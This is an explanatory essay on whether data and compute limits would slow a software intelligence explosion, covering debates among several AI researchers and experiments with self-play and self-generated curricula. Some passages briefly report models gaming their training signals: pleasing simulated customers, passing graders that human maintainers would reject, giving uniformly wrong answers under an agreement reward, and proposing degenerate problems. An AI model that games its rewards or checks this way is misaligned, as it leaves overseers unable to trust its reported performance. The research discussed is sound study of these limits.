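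Suppose each step in the example is one doubling of software efficiency. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips, it takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long as the last. Davidson acknowledges that software might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some techniques work better at larger scale. That would halve *r*, so each doubling would take 2.25 times as much research as the last and 1.125 times as long, and progress would no longer accelerate.

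*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates, using a proxy for AI laboratories, that accounting for limited compute cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Davidson counts this as a compute bottleneck rather than a data one. If he is right that data limits are a constant handicap, they change only how long the steps take, so limited compute is the more serious threat to an explosion.

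### Better environments as part of the trend

In 2025 some people thought that developers had been training on poor RL environments and that capabilities would jump once good ones arrived. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued against this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Greenblatt wrote that developers had been acquiring better environments all along and that a substantial part of recent progress probably came from them. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, several of which look enormous to the people working on them, and it would slow if the advances stopped coming.

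Greenblatt expects that know-how about making data will be less useful than other kinds of algorithmic progress for models several years later, so keeping up the improvement in environments may take continual work.

In the comments on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, one reader doubted that the trend already included everything useful, since companies are short of people and of ways to test ideas. Another pointed out that making data and environments is a central part of AI research, perhaps a third of it. If so, automating environment construction would be a large part of automating the research.

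Greenblatt expected models to automate environment building gradually, because they can help engineers build mediocre environments before they can build high-quality ones alone. He guessed that engineers took a few days to build a good new class of environment. On that estimate, a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability to do the job mostly by itself, which he expected in about three years, or late 2028.

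The hours refer to how long a task takes a human expert, as in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on that measure, was just over an hour at 80% reliability. Reaching 24 hours would take about 4.5 more doublings. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, that would happen in late 2028, which matches Greenblatt's guess. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would bring the date forward to mid-2027, but it forecasts that growth will slow again.

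Greenblatt has since concluded that he underestimated the models. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reported that they could often complete software projects that would take a person months or years, provided the results were cheap and easy to check. He had expected models' time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated that they were around 20 times as long. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

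Building environments may not benefit as much. Greenblatt thought it might not count as an easy task to check, because it's hard to tell whether an environment is any good. He was also unsure how much harm a fair number of flawed environments would do. When he gave a model a difficult AI research problem, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It mostly tried small adjustments, and it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Greenblatt thought this kind of judgement was improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to work as agents.

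In August 2026, Greenblatt and Dwarkesh Patel debated the role of human experts on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt thought environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers knew better which ones to build and used huge amounts of AI labour to build them. He said AI research would have gone about as well without the last two doublings of expert-made data. Patel replied that making GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, better at coding would have been very difficult without any human experts.

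They could both be right. Removing two doublings of expert data still leaves a quarter of it, while Patel's example leaves none. A modest amount may be essential even if more adds little. Greenblatt suggested comparing a training pipeline that uses current methods and very few experts with one that uses 2024 methods and many experts. He predicts that the one with few experts would do quite well.

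### Losses that grow with scale

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his blog Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives reasons to expect the handicap to grow. He accepts that models will help improve their successors, but thinks developers will lose more effort to friction and repetition as they add compute and agents. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. If that means steps of equal length, the handicap in the example above would have to grow 1.33-fold with each step.

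Adding agents eventually stops helping much. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, from computer architecture. Under this law, the part of a job that workers can't share limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If 90% of a project can be shared, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents only ten times as fast. Copies of similar models also tend to produce similar solutions. Agents could easily share the work of writing training tasks, but they would all have to wait for a training run to find out whether the tasks helped.

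Amdahl's law assumes that the workers don't improve, but in an intelligence explosion they would. Better AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and so need fewer training runs. Greenblatt allows for steep diminishing returns, and his median forecast is still that AI will make four or five years' worth of progress in the first year after it matches the top human experts at AI research.

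Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can improve a single score, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but the best researchers get many improvements to work together. In Lambert's experience, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. A reader replied that this argument fails because models will soon be able to generate nearly unlimited useful mathematical data. But a developer couldn't learn from such data which improvements work well together.

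Greenblatt argues more convincingly that developers can give models small research tasks with clear scores, such as training a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. The scores show partial success, and improvements found separately usually add up. Greenblatt expects skills learned this way to transfer fairly well to real AI research. He thinks the hardest choice to check is what to include in the largest training runs, because developers get so few attempts. They could instead do more of their work at smaller scale and accept a one-time loss of efficiency.

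Cindy Wu raised a related objection with Patel, who by November 2026 had changed his mind and expected superintelligence by 2030. She argued that someone has to define a score that models can't game, and that this is mostly done through data and environments. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, including loss on unseen text, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open maths problems it can solve. He argues that a real advance in learning improves results on many of them at once. He adds that public pretraining datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

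This is a good answer for pretraining, where the score is simple and AI researchers already have the skills they need. It's less convincing for later stages of training, because a developer can know that a model is slow to master a new game without knowing which training tasks would make it faster.

### Unwritten skills and new paradigms

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that he expects a longer takeoff partly because much of what AI researchers know isn't in any dataset. People learn from experience how to design experiments, coordinate dozens of research projects and run enormous computing clusters, and some of the relevant studies haven't been done yet. Even a model that learns from fewer examples would need some, and Reed expects that collecting them would take months and that the first attempt wouldn't work.

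AI companies have an advantage in automating AI research because it is their own work. Davidson points out that they can watch closely where their AI systems go wrong and build demonstrations, tests and environments to fix the problem. Greenblatt suggests turning experiments from real projects into training environments once the results are in. Both approaches would create some of the records that Reed thinks are missing, but only as fast as the experiments finish, so the largest and slowest ones would provide few examples. Davidson's comment to Transformer that "The market economy will find a way" is less helpful, since money can't do much to shorten an experiment that has to run for weeks.

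A reader of Davidson's essay doubted that an explosion could accelerate before AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because researchers must keep updating their judgment of which experiments are worthwhile as the field changes. Davidson partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he expects people to keep doing the parts of the work for which there is little data. Without people, AI systems would have to rely on constant checking and very long reasoning, which he concedes would slow the work considerably.

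Reed also doubts that even a very good automated researcher would be as good at inventing new paradigms. Lambert has the same worry, and expects AI to speed up work on known approaches without producing the next one. Patel disagrees in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), citing the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel thinks AI will be good at finding such ideas because it is persistent and can connect work from neighbouring fields. Greenblatt similarly regards machine learning as a shallow field compared with mathematics, and thinks most machine learning breakthroughs depend on getting many small details right.

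The transformer example is weaker than it looks, because an idea that seems obvious afterwards may have been hard to pick out from hundreds of others at the time. But if Reed and Lambert are right, the paradigm tax matters less, since it applies only to techniques that AI invents. Human writing about the transformer would stay useful for longer, and progress would depend on how much further AI could take the methods it already knows.

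## Arguments about learning other work without data from the world

Automated AI researchers might invent a much better learning algorithm and still have little data for training it to do work outside their own field. A restaurant manager, for example, draws up rotas, orders stock, handles complaints, notices when the kitchen is falling behind, and decides what to serve and what to charge. An AI company has plenty of text about restaurants but few records of managers doing this work.

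*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would not quickly become superhuman at work such as management or military planning. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects such systems to score ever higher on tests of these skills without getting much better at the work itself.

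### Reed's argument

Reed starts from the premise that AI systems get good at what they can practise. He cites their uneven abilities, such as a model that could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize's account of its own work, in which an engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a frontier model. He accepts that reinforcement learning may transfer better than these examples suggest, but wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that it does.

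For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Software is an exception, because the code online is the work itself. Reed compares training a model for other jobs to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game system, on chess commentary instead of games. His own test is the card game Dominion. Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the game but doesn't play it very well.

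Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. He guesses that without the internet, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing the data for AI coding. Even ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work. He thinks most other jobs are now where coding would have been without the internet.

This seems too strong, because some relevant data usually exists. A person can learn a lot about restaurants from a book, and a better algorithm might learn more from the same book than today's models do. Still, Reed's point holds for particular facts, such as what people in one neighbourhood will pay for lunch.

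Developers could try to simulate the missing experience. Reed doubts that this would work, partly because AI researchers can't tell whether a system is improving at a job they don't understand. Even in software, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automated graders accept. In a simulated restaurant, the customers would behave as the designer guessed, and a model could learn to please them rather than real customers. A reader of another essay on data made the same point about biology, arguing that nobody can simulate a cell without understanding it well enough to model it.

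Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they buy, so some information doesn't exist until a market produces it. For example, there is no data on whether customers will come back for a dish that no restaurant has served.

That limits human managers too, and they cope by trying things. The market argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI system could know how to run a better restaurant than anyone else before it had worked in one, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could replace an experienced manager and learn on the job.

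| Part of the manager's job | How an AI system could practise it | What the practice would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotas, stock orders and accounts | Simulation, in copies of ordinary office software | Little, because a program can check most of the results |
| Calming an angry customer, or noticing that the kitchen is in trouble | Recordings of managers at work | What would have happened if the manager had acted differently |
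| Choosing a menu and prices for a new site | Opening the restaurant and seeing who comes back | Nothing, but the results take months |

Developers already build environments like those in the first row. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Excel in which a model has to build a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a reference solution.

### Data collection as a speed limit

AI researcher Will DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that the speed of automation will depend directly on how fast developers can collect data about the economy. DePue is more optimistic than Reed about current methods, and thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning could already automate most knowledge work with enough data. In DePue's view, models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had covered those fields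 as well as they have covered code.

That comparison leaves out verification. A developer with a million legal opinions would still need a way to tell good advice from bad, and no test suite can do that. But DePue's broader claim doesn't depend on the comparison. Much of the knowledge people use at work is in private files or in their heads, and no learning algorithm can recover information that nobody wrote down.

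DePue also expects the last pieces of data to be among the most valuable. A system that does 99% of a job still needs a person nearby, so a dataset that supplies the last 1% can justify a very high price. In a restaurant, that 1% might include a freezer failing on a Saturday night. The rarity of such events makes data on them both valuable and slow to collect.

Reed cites the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating AI laboratories "as a black box separate from the world". Reed also credits Bradley with suggesting that jobs may change as companies adopt AI. For instance, if AI assistants start booking most restaurant tables, recordings of managers taking telephone bookings would become much less useful. Developers would then need new data from workplaces that already use AI, and couldn't collect it all in advance.

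Dwarkesh Patel used to be one of the best-known advocates of this side. In June 2026, he wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models needed "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of experts at work) in every field. He pointed to job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. He also did not think larger models would solve the problem, because model size and data contribute separately to a model's error in the standard scaling formula. Even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same result.

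In June, Patel left open whether automated AI researchers could find something better than today's methods. By November he thought they could, and he thought AI might match the best human experts in every field as early as 2027. His view of existing models has changed less. Replying to critics later that month, he said AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't edit his videos. His June comparisons are still useful evidence about today's models, but he no longer thinks they rule out a fast transition.

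### Whether learning algorithms transfer

In his essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson accepts that trained models transfer badly, but argues that the algorithms that train them transfer well. A neural network trained on chess can't play Go, yet AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Researchers designed the transformer for language, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, where it helped people hunt, and people now use it for medicine and string theory. On this view, the unevenness that Reed describes is a property of trained networks and gives little evidence of how a new algorithm would learn.

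Patel now makes a similar argument. He notes that researchers developed reasoning models on school-level maths and simple coding problems, and that those models turned out to be useful in many other fields.

Davidson thinks that AI will learn from real-world data at least as efficiently as people by the end of a software intelligence explosion. One route is a better way of training models from scratch, though he is unsure about this route because it's unclear how much more sample-efficient such training has become. Another is in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material it is given without changing its weights. He expects models will need to keep their notes as internal numerical "thoughts" instead of words for this to work over months on a job. Models could also make synthetic data from a few real examples, or AI researchers could search for an entirely new approach.

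Reed thinks this would be difficult because researchers would have no realistic set of problems on which to compare learning algorithms. Davidson answers that they would develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and maths, and then measure how fast it learns very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an awkward government IT system. They would keep the algorithms that also learn these quickly and check them on a few real jobs.

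This answers much of Reed's objection, because the researchers can find out that one algorithm learns unfamiliar software in a tenth of the time another takes without understanding restaurants. But it assumes that moving from their digital tasks to running a restaurant is no harder for an algorithm than moving from one digital task to another.

### Slow and noisy feedback

Davidson's examples are weakest as evidence that AI can learn other work without data from the world. AlphaZero's games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play them almost instantly. The transformer also worked on images, but researchers needed huge numbers of images to train it.

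The transformer architecture works for robot control, but Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended tasks, while a person can learn to operate a robot arm within hours. He estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenage driver, even counting everything the teenager saw while growing up. An article in Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars followed a similar path to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because developers could not safely let the cars learn by crashing.

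These cases show that today's algorithms learn slowly in the physical world, but a much better algorithm might learn quickly there. People are the best evidence that fast learning from messy feedback is possible, but Davidson needs transfer in the opposite direction from the human example. Evolution shaped human learning in a slow, noisy physical world, and people later applied it to clean problems such as algebra. AI researchers would start from clean problems and hope that the result worked on messy ones. Davidson replies that evolution didn't aim for transfer, whereas AI companies can aim for it and measure their progress. That is a real advantage, but he supports his case with examples rather than measurements of transfer from digital to physical work.

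Some delays would remain even with a perfect learning algorithm. Suppose a restaurant takes £5,000 on an average day, with a standard deviation of £1,000, and the manager wants to know whether a new menu raises takings by 2%, or £100. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the manager needs

days with each menu = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1,000 ÷ 100)² ≈ 1,570

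Trying both menus would take more than eight years. A 10% difference would show up in about four months.

A cleverer manager might halve the unexplained variation by allowing for the weather and the day of the week, which would cut the eight years to about two. A company with 1,000 similar restaurants could get the same answer in days by trying the menus at many sites at once. But if regular customers take six months to drift away, the company can't measure that loss in a week, even with 1,000 restaurants.

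Developers could build delays and random variation into simulated tasks, and a model trained on them might learn to weigh weak evidence sensibly. The model would still have to find out what a particular restaurant's customers like.

### How much data a better learner would need

Both sides agree that trained models transfer poorly and that AI would need some real experience to master most jobs. As Transformer reports, they also mostly agree that even a fully general AI would have to wait for slow experiments, such as trials of medicines meant to slow ageing. They disagree mainly about how much real-world data a much better learner would need for each job.

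Davidson estimates that if the whole world cooperated, developers could collect enough data in a few months. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give the AI company about 300 years of experience in that job. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people.

Whether 300 years is enough depends on the learner. Suppose a person becomes a competent restaurant manager after three years of practice, and that recorded experience is as useful as practice:

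| Data the AI needs, compared with a person | Experience needed | Time for 1,000 people to record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 3 years | About a day |
| 100 times as much | 300 years | Just under 4 months |
| 10,000 times as much | 30,000 years | 30 years |

Davidson's plan therefore leaves a lot of room for error. His algorithm could need 100 times as much data as a person and still learn the job from four months of recordings. If it needed 10,000 times as much, which is within the range of Patel's driving comparison, Reed and DePue would be right that data collection is the bottleneck.

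The assumption about recordings is optimistic, though, because a camera captures what managers did but not what would have happened if they had acted differently, and often not what they were thinking. Recordings also contain few examples of rare events. If a restaurant's freezer fails once every five years, 300 years of recordings include about 60 failures. That might be plenty for a learner as good as a person but far too few for today's models. Davidson concedes that for skills specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the only person who does the job, so adding more people wouldn't help.

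Reed's doubts about collecting records of AI research apply to other work too. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need time to learn how to use the recordings. Recordings of experts are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson answers that developers would no longer be using current methods, and that a better algorithm could learn from messy experience as people do. His argument depends on that algorithm being able to use the recordings and also needing fewer of them.

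### Whether firms would share their data

Companies own much of the data and may not want to sell it. A restaurant chain's advantage may lie in how it chooses sites, trains staff and sets prices. If an AI company trained a model on the chain's records of these decisions and sold the model to everyone, the chain's competitors would gain the same abilities. Davidson acknowledges that companies refuse by default today, and that the most successful sales pitch to businesses is "we will never train on your data".

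A reader of DePue's essay thought this resistance would grow. As data becomes scarcer, its owners can bargain harder, and the reader expected most large companies to insist that AI suppliers keep none of their data. The reader also said that many publishers that sold training data to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 regret it because they now value that data much more highly.

One reply is that an AI company could offer more than the chain's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares, because a model trained on the chain's data could create far more value across the economy than the chain could earn by itself. Davidson admits that some chief executives would refuse because they want to keep running their businesses, and others would hold out for a better price.

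He illustrates holding out with three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the only scarce input and takes $4. The two sellers' businesses are then worth $1 between them, down from $2, so no pair wants to sell without the third. A deal among all three is also unstable, because at least one company would get $3 or less and could make $4 by staying out. An AI company could get around this with a contract that takes effect only if all three sign. A company that refused would then be left with its original $1, although the three could still argue over how to divide the $9.

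Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals. The AI company would train a model on the chain's data and let only that chain use it, so the chain would keep its advantage. The reader who predicted refusal proposed something similar, in which models learn inside the data owner's systems and pass nothing back to the developer. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin have raised $110 million for Noeri, a start-up with a related aim of building powerful models from the proprietary data of separate organisations.

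Exclusive deals require a much more efficient learning algorithm, because the AI has only one company's data to learn from. A chain with 20 managers produces less than seven years of experience in four months, compared with 300 years from the pooled recordings. On the assumptions in the table, the chain's recordings would be enough only if the AI needed no more than about twice as much data as a person. A year of recordings would raise that limit to about seven times. Davidson's answer to refusal therefore works best if he is right that AI will learn as efficiently as people, and helps developers little if AI still needs 100 times as much data.

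Even an exclusive deal could fall through. The chain might not trust the AI company to keep its promise, and managers might refuse to make recordings that would train their replacement. Privacy law could delay the use of customer data, though Davidson doubts it would be a strong barrier, because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers and could do the training on their own systems. He thinks competition would eventually overcome most of this resistance, since a chain that refused would struggle once a rival had cut its costs with AI. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), he added that the explosion wouldn't stop if AI excelled in the laboratory but not in the world.

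Davidson limits his guess to competitive industries, and a public hospital or government department would face less pressure from competition. Reed expects the owners of such data to have more power than they realise, and suggests that Europe's long record in science and industry could give it some leverage over AI companies. If owners refuse to sell, AI companies could go into business themselves, taking over one industry at a time. DePue likewise suggests running companies at a loss to get their data. An AI company with its own restaurants could record every shift and try any menu, but it would have to find premises, hire staff and wait for customers, so its AI would learn the job only as fast as the business grew.

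## Experiments with self-play and self-made curricula

A program can learn a board game through self-play, generating its own training data by playing both sides. The rules determine the result of each game with almost no computation. The opponent is as strong as the learner and improves along with it, so the games don't become too easy. Two equal players each win about half of their decisive games, and a program also learns the most from reinforcement learning on tasks it passes half the time, so self-play provides the right level of difficulty.

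### Games, obstacle courses and proofs

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. A search uses those estimates to look ahead through hundreds of continuations, and usually picks a better move than the network would by itself. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search picked and the final result of the game, which makes the next search stronger.

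AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. Those four hours took a lot of compute, and most of the hardware was used to generate training data. DeepMind ran 5,000 chips to play AlphaZero's games against itself and 64 newer ones to train the network on them.

Most subjects don't involve playing against an opponent, so somebody has to supply the tasks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that supplying them could become a bottleneck over the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to do with 10,000 times as much compute and algorithms ten years ahead of their time. They wouldn't if they had nothing suitable to train on. He didn't think fast progress on Go was good evidence against such a bottleneck, because better environments might have brought much more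 progress towards general intelligence.

POET, a 2019 program from Uber AI Labs, built its own tasks, which were obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It made small random changes to existing courses and kept the new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. POET's walkers crossed some of the hardest courses after practising on easier ones, while walkers trained directly on those hard courses failed.

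PAIRED (2020) added a way to avoid impossible tasks. One program built mazes and two others tried to solve them. The builder's reward was the second solver's score minus the first's, so it gained nothing from a maze that neither could solve. It did best with mazes that were possible but still too hard for the first solver.

In mathematics, software that checks proofs can take the place of a game's rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) drew random diagrams, and a symbolic engine deduced everything it could about them. Working backwards from each result gave about 100 million synthetic theorems with proofs. A language model trained on these learned to suggest extra points and lines, which the engine couldn't add on its own. The combined system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

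AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, worked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It practised on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written by people. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, which together earned a silver-medal score. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed version of Google's Gemini model wrote these variants, so the problem writer did not improve with the solver.

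### Why difficulty has to keep moving

As with the wasted maths problems, eight pass-or-fail attempts teach a model nothing if they all get the same score. If the model solves a task with probability *q*,

chance that the attempts differ = 1 − *q*⁸ − (1 − *q*)⁸

This is 8% when *q* is 1% and 99% when *q* is 50%. A developer therefore needs about 104 attempts to get one useful group from tasks with a 1% pass rate, compared with about eight at 50%.

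The formula is symmetric, so if a model improves from solving a task half the time to solving it 99% of the time, the chance of a useful group falls from 99% to 8%. A task generator therefore has to produce harder tasks as the model improves.

### One model as proposer and solver

Language models can act as both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. In many experiments, the same model plays both roles with different instructions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with tasks based on Python programs.

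Suppose the model writes a program that squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, and picks 37 as the input. Python runs the program and gets 19, because 37² is 1,369. The model then has to work out the output from the program and the input. In a second type of task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works, such as 37 or 17. In a third type, it has to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

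Python throws out tasks that don't run. The model attempts each remaining task several times, Python scores the attempts, and training updates the model as both proposer and solver. The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the pass rate, or zero if every attempt fails. With eight attempts per task, the proposer's reward is highest on average when each attempt has about a one-in-four chance of success.

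Absolute Zero raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The 7B model gained 15.2 points in maths, although this training used only code tasks. Absolute Zero also beat similar systems trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples, by an average of 1.8 points. It used no outside tasks, but its starting models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

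*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes Python. Its proposer writes 8,000 maths questions, and the solver, a separate copy of the same model, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key. A question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the key, which removes questions that are too easy and many that make no sense.

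They ran this loop on Qwen3-4B, a 4B model from Alibaba, and had Gemini check how often the answer key was right:

| Rounds of self-play | Average maths score | Answer key correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round reversed part of it. The project page for *R-Zero* gives similar figures for an 8B model, which gained 4.2 points in the first round and only 1.3 in the next two.

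All the model sizes tested eventually got worse, though larger models took longer to do so. The questions got harder and the majority vote became less reliable, but this probably explains only part of the decline. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its majority-vote answers were still correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output.

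### Adding documents and human examples

A model that writes questions from memory can't learn facts it doesn't already have. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead used passages from 20,000 documents. A proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and a solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The passage supplies the correct answer, so this works in subjects where no program can check an answer.

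Four models between 3B and 8B gained 5.7 to 11.9 points on average across tests of maths and general reasoning, and they kept improving throughout the 640-step run. To see whether both roles had improved, Liu and colleagues tested later versions of each against an early version of the other. The early solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later proposers, while the pass rate on the early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. A fixed 32B proposer produced smaller gains, even though it was at least four times as large as the solver. A proposer that improves alongside the solver therefore seems to have helped more than a stronger one that stays fixed, which is encouraging for a developer that has no stronger model to use.

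A small amount of human data also helps. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added up to 5% of a collection of 232,000 human-labelled questions to the R-Zero loop. The proposer sees up to five of them as examples, and the solver trains on them along with the synthetic questions. They call the method R-Few, and it delayed the plateau that they saw with R-Zero. Their comparison averages nine tests of maths and general reasoning:

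| Method | Outside material | 4B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary RL | All 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from the SPICE experiments, so differences of about a point between rows mean little. Still, the 8B model did about as well with 5% of the human questions as with all of them, while the 4B model did not. Human data seems easier to replace as models get larger, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The methods that used no human data scored two to three points below SPICE and R-Few in most of these comparisons.

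Other papers have applied the self-play loop to new areas. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains models on optimisation problems that a mathematical solver checks.

### Breaking and repairing real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used real code repositories instead of short programs. The model gets a working repository and has to find out how to run its tests. It then breaks the code, for example by deleting part of it or undoing an old fix, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the original tests pass on the working code and fail on the broken code. The same model then has to repair the code. A failed repair can become a new task, because it leaves the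 code broken in a different way.

The experiment started with a 32B model from Meta that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a second copy trained in the same repositories with human-written issues and tests. The run lasted only 150 steps, so it doesn't show where the gains would have stopped. Of its 512 chips, 448 generated attempts and 64 did the training, a ratio of seven to one, which is lower than AlphaZero's.

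An explicit reward for matching difficulty to the solver's ability may not be necessary. When Wei and colleagues instead rewarded the proposer for any valid bug, regardless of how often the solver fixed it, training worked almost as well. They think a pass rate from a handful of attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from. But training on a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs was clearly worse. The proposer seems to have kept up with the solver because both were the same improving model.

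The results also depended on the instructions. When told only to introduce bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or to draw on the project's history worked better. People had supplied both the repositories and an idea of what makes a good bug.

### Why gains level off

Three experiments from 2026 examined what goes wrong when self-play continues. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written, starting from 14% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 67–71% in runs where a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. It reached 67% even when the model's reward for solving was agreement among its own answers, as in R-Zero. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

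The unfiltered programs included many whose output depended on chance, such as the order in which Python prints a set. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Scoring against Python's output didn't help, because these programs had no single correct output. So a wrong answer key may do less damage than questions with no definite answer. Even with the filter on, learning eventually reached a ceiling, which Pu and colleagues attributed to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems.

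A question can also have a definite answer and the right difficulty and still be useless. Bailey and colleagues tried to get a 7B model for Lean proofs, already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, to solve as many of 3,323 problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, a proposer writes an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores the new problem on how relevant and how cleanly stated it is.

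After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the problems than a 671B model from the same family solved with four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made millions of attempts at the same problems during training. Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which is a better measure.

They then removed parts of the method:

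- Without the Guide, the proposer drifted towards long statements joined by "or". These made up more than 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the originals. The solver had more problems to learn from but solved fewer of the targets.
- When the proposer didn't see the unsolved problems, it still wrote plenty of suitably hard ones, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
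- When the proposer stayed fixed, as in AlphaProof, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, and the supply of useful ones shrank.

A curve fitted to the results suggests that even the full method would level off at about 67% of the problems, however long training continues. That is about seven points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The estimated ceiling without the Guide is 65.5%, so the Guide adds little more than the 1.1 points that Bailey and colleagues treat as noise. The Guide also took human work, because they read generated problems during a long trial run and rewrote its instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

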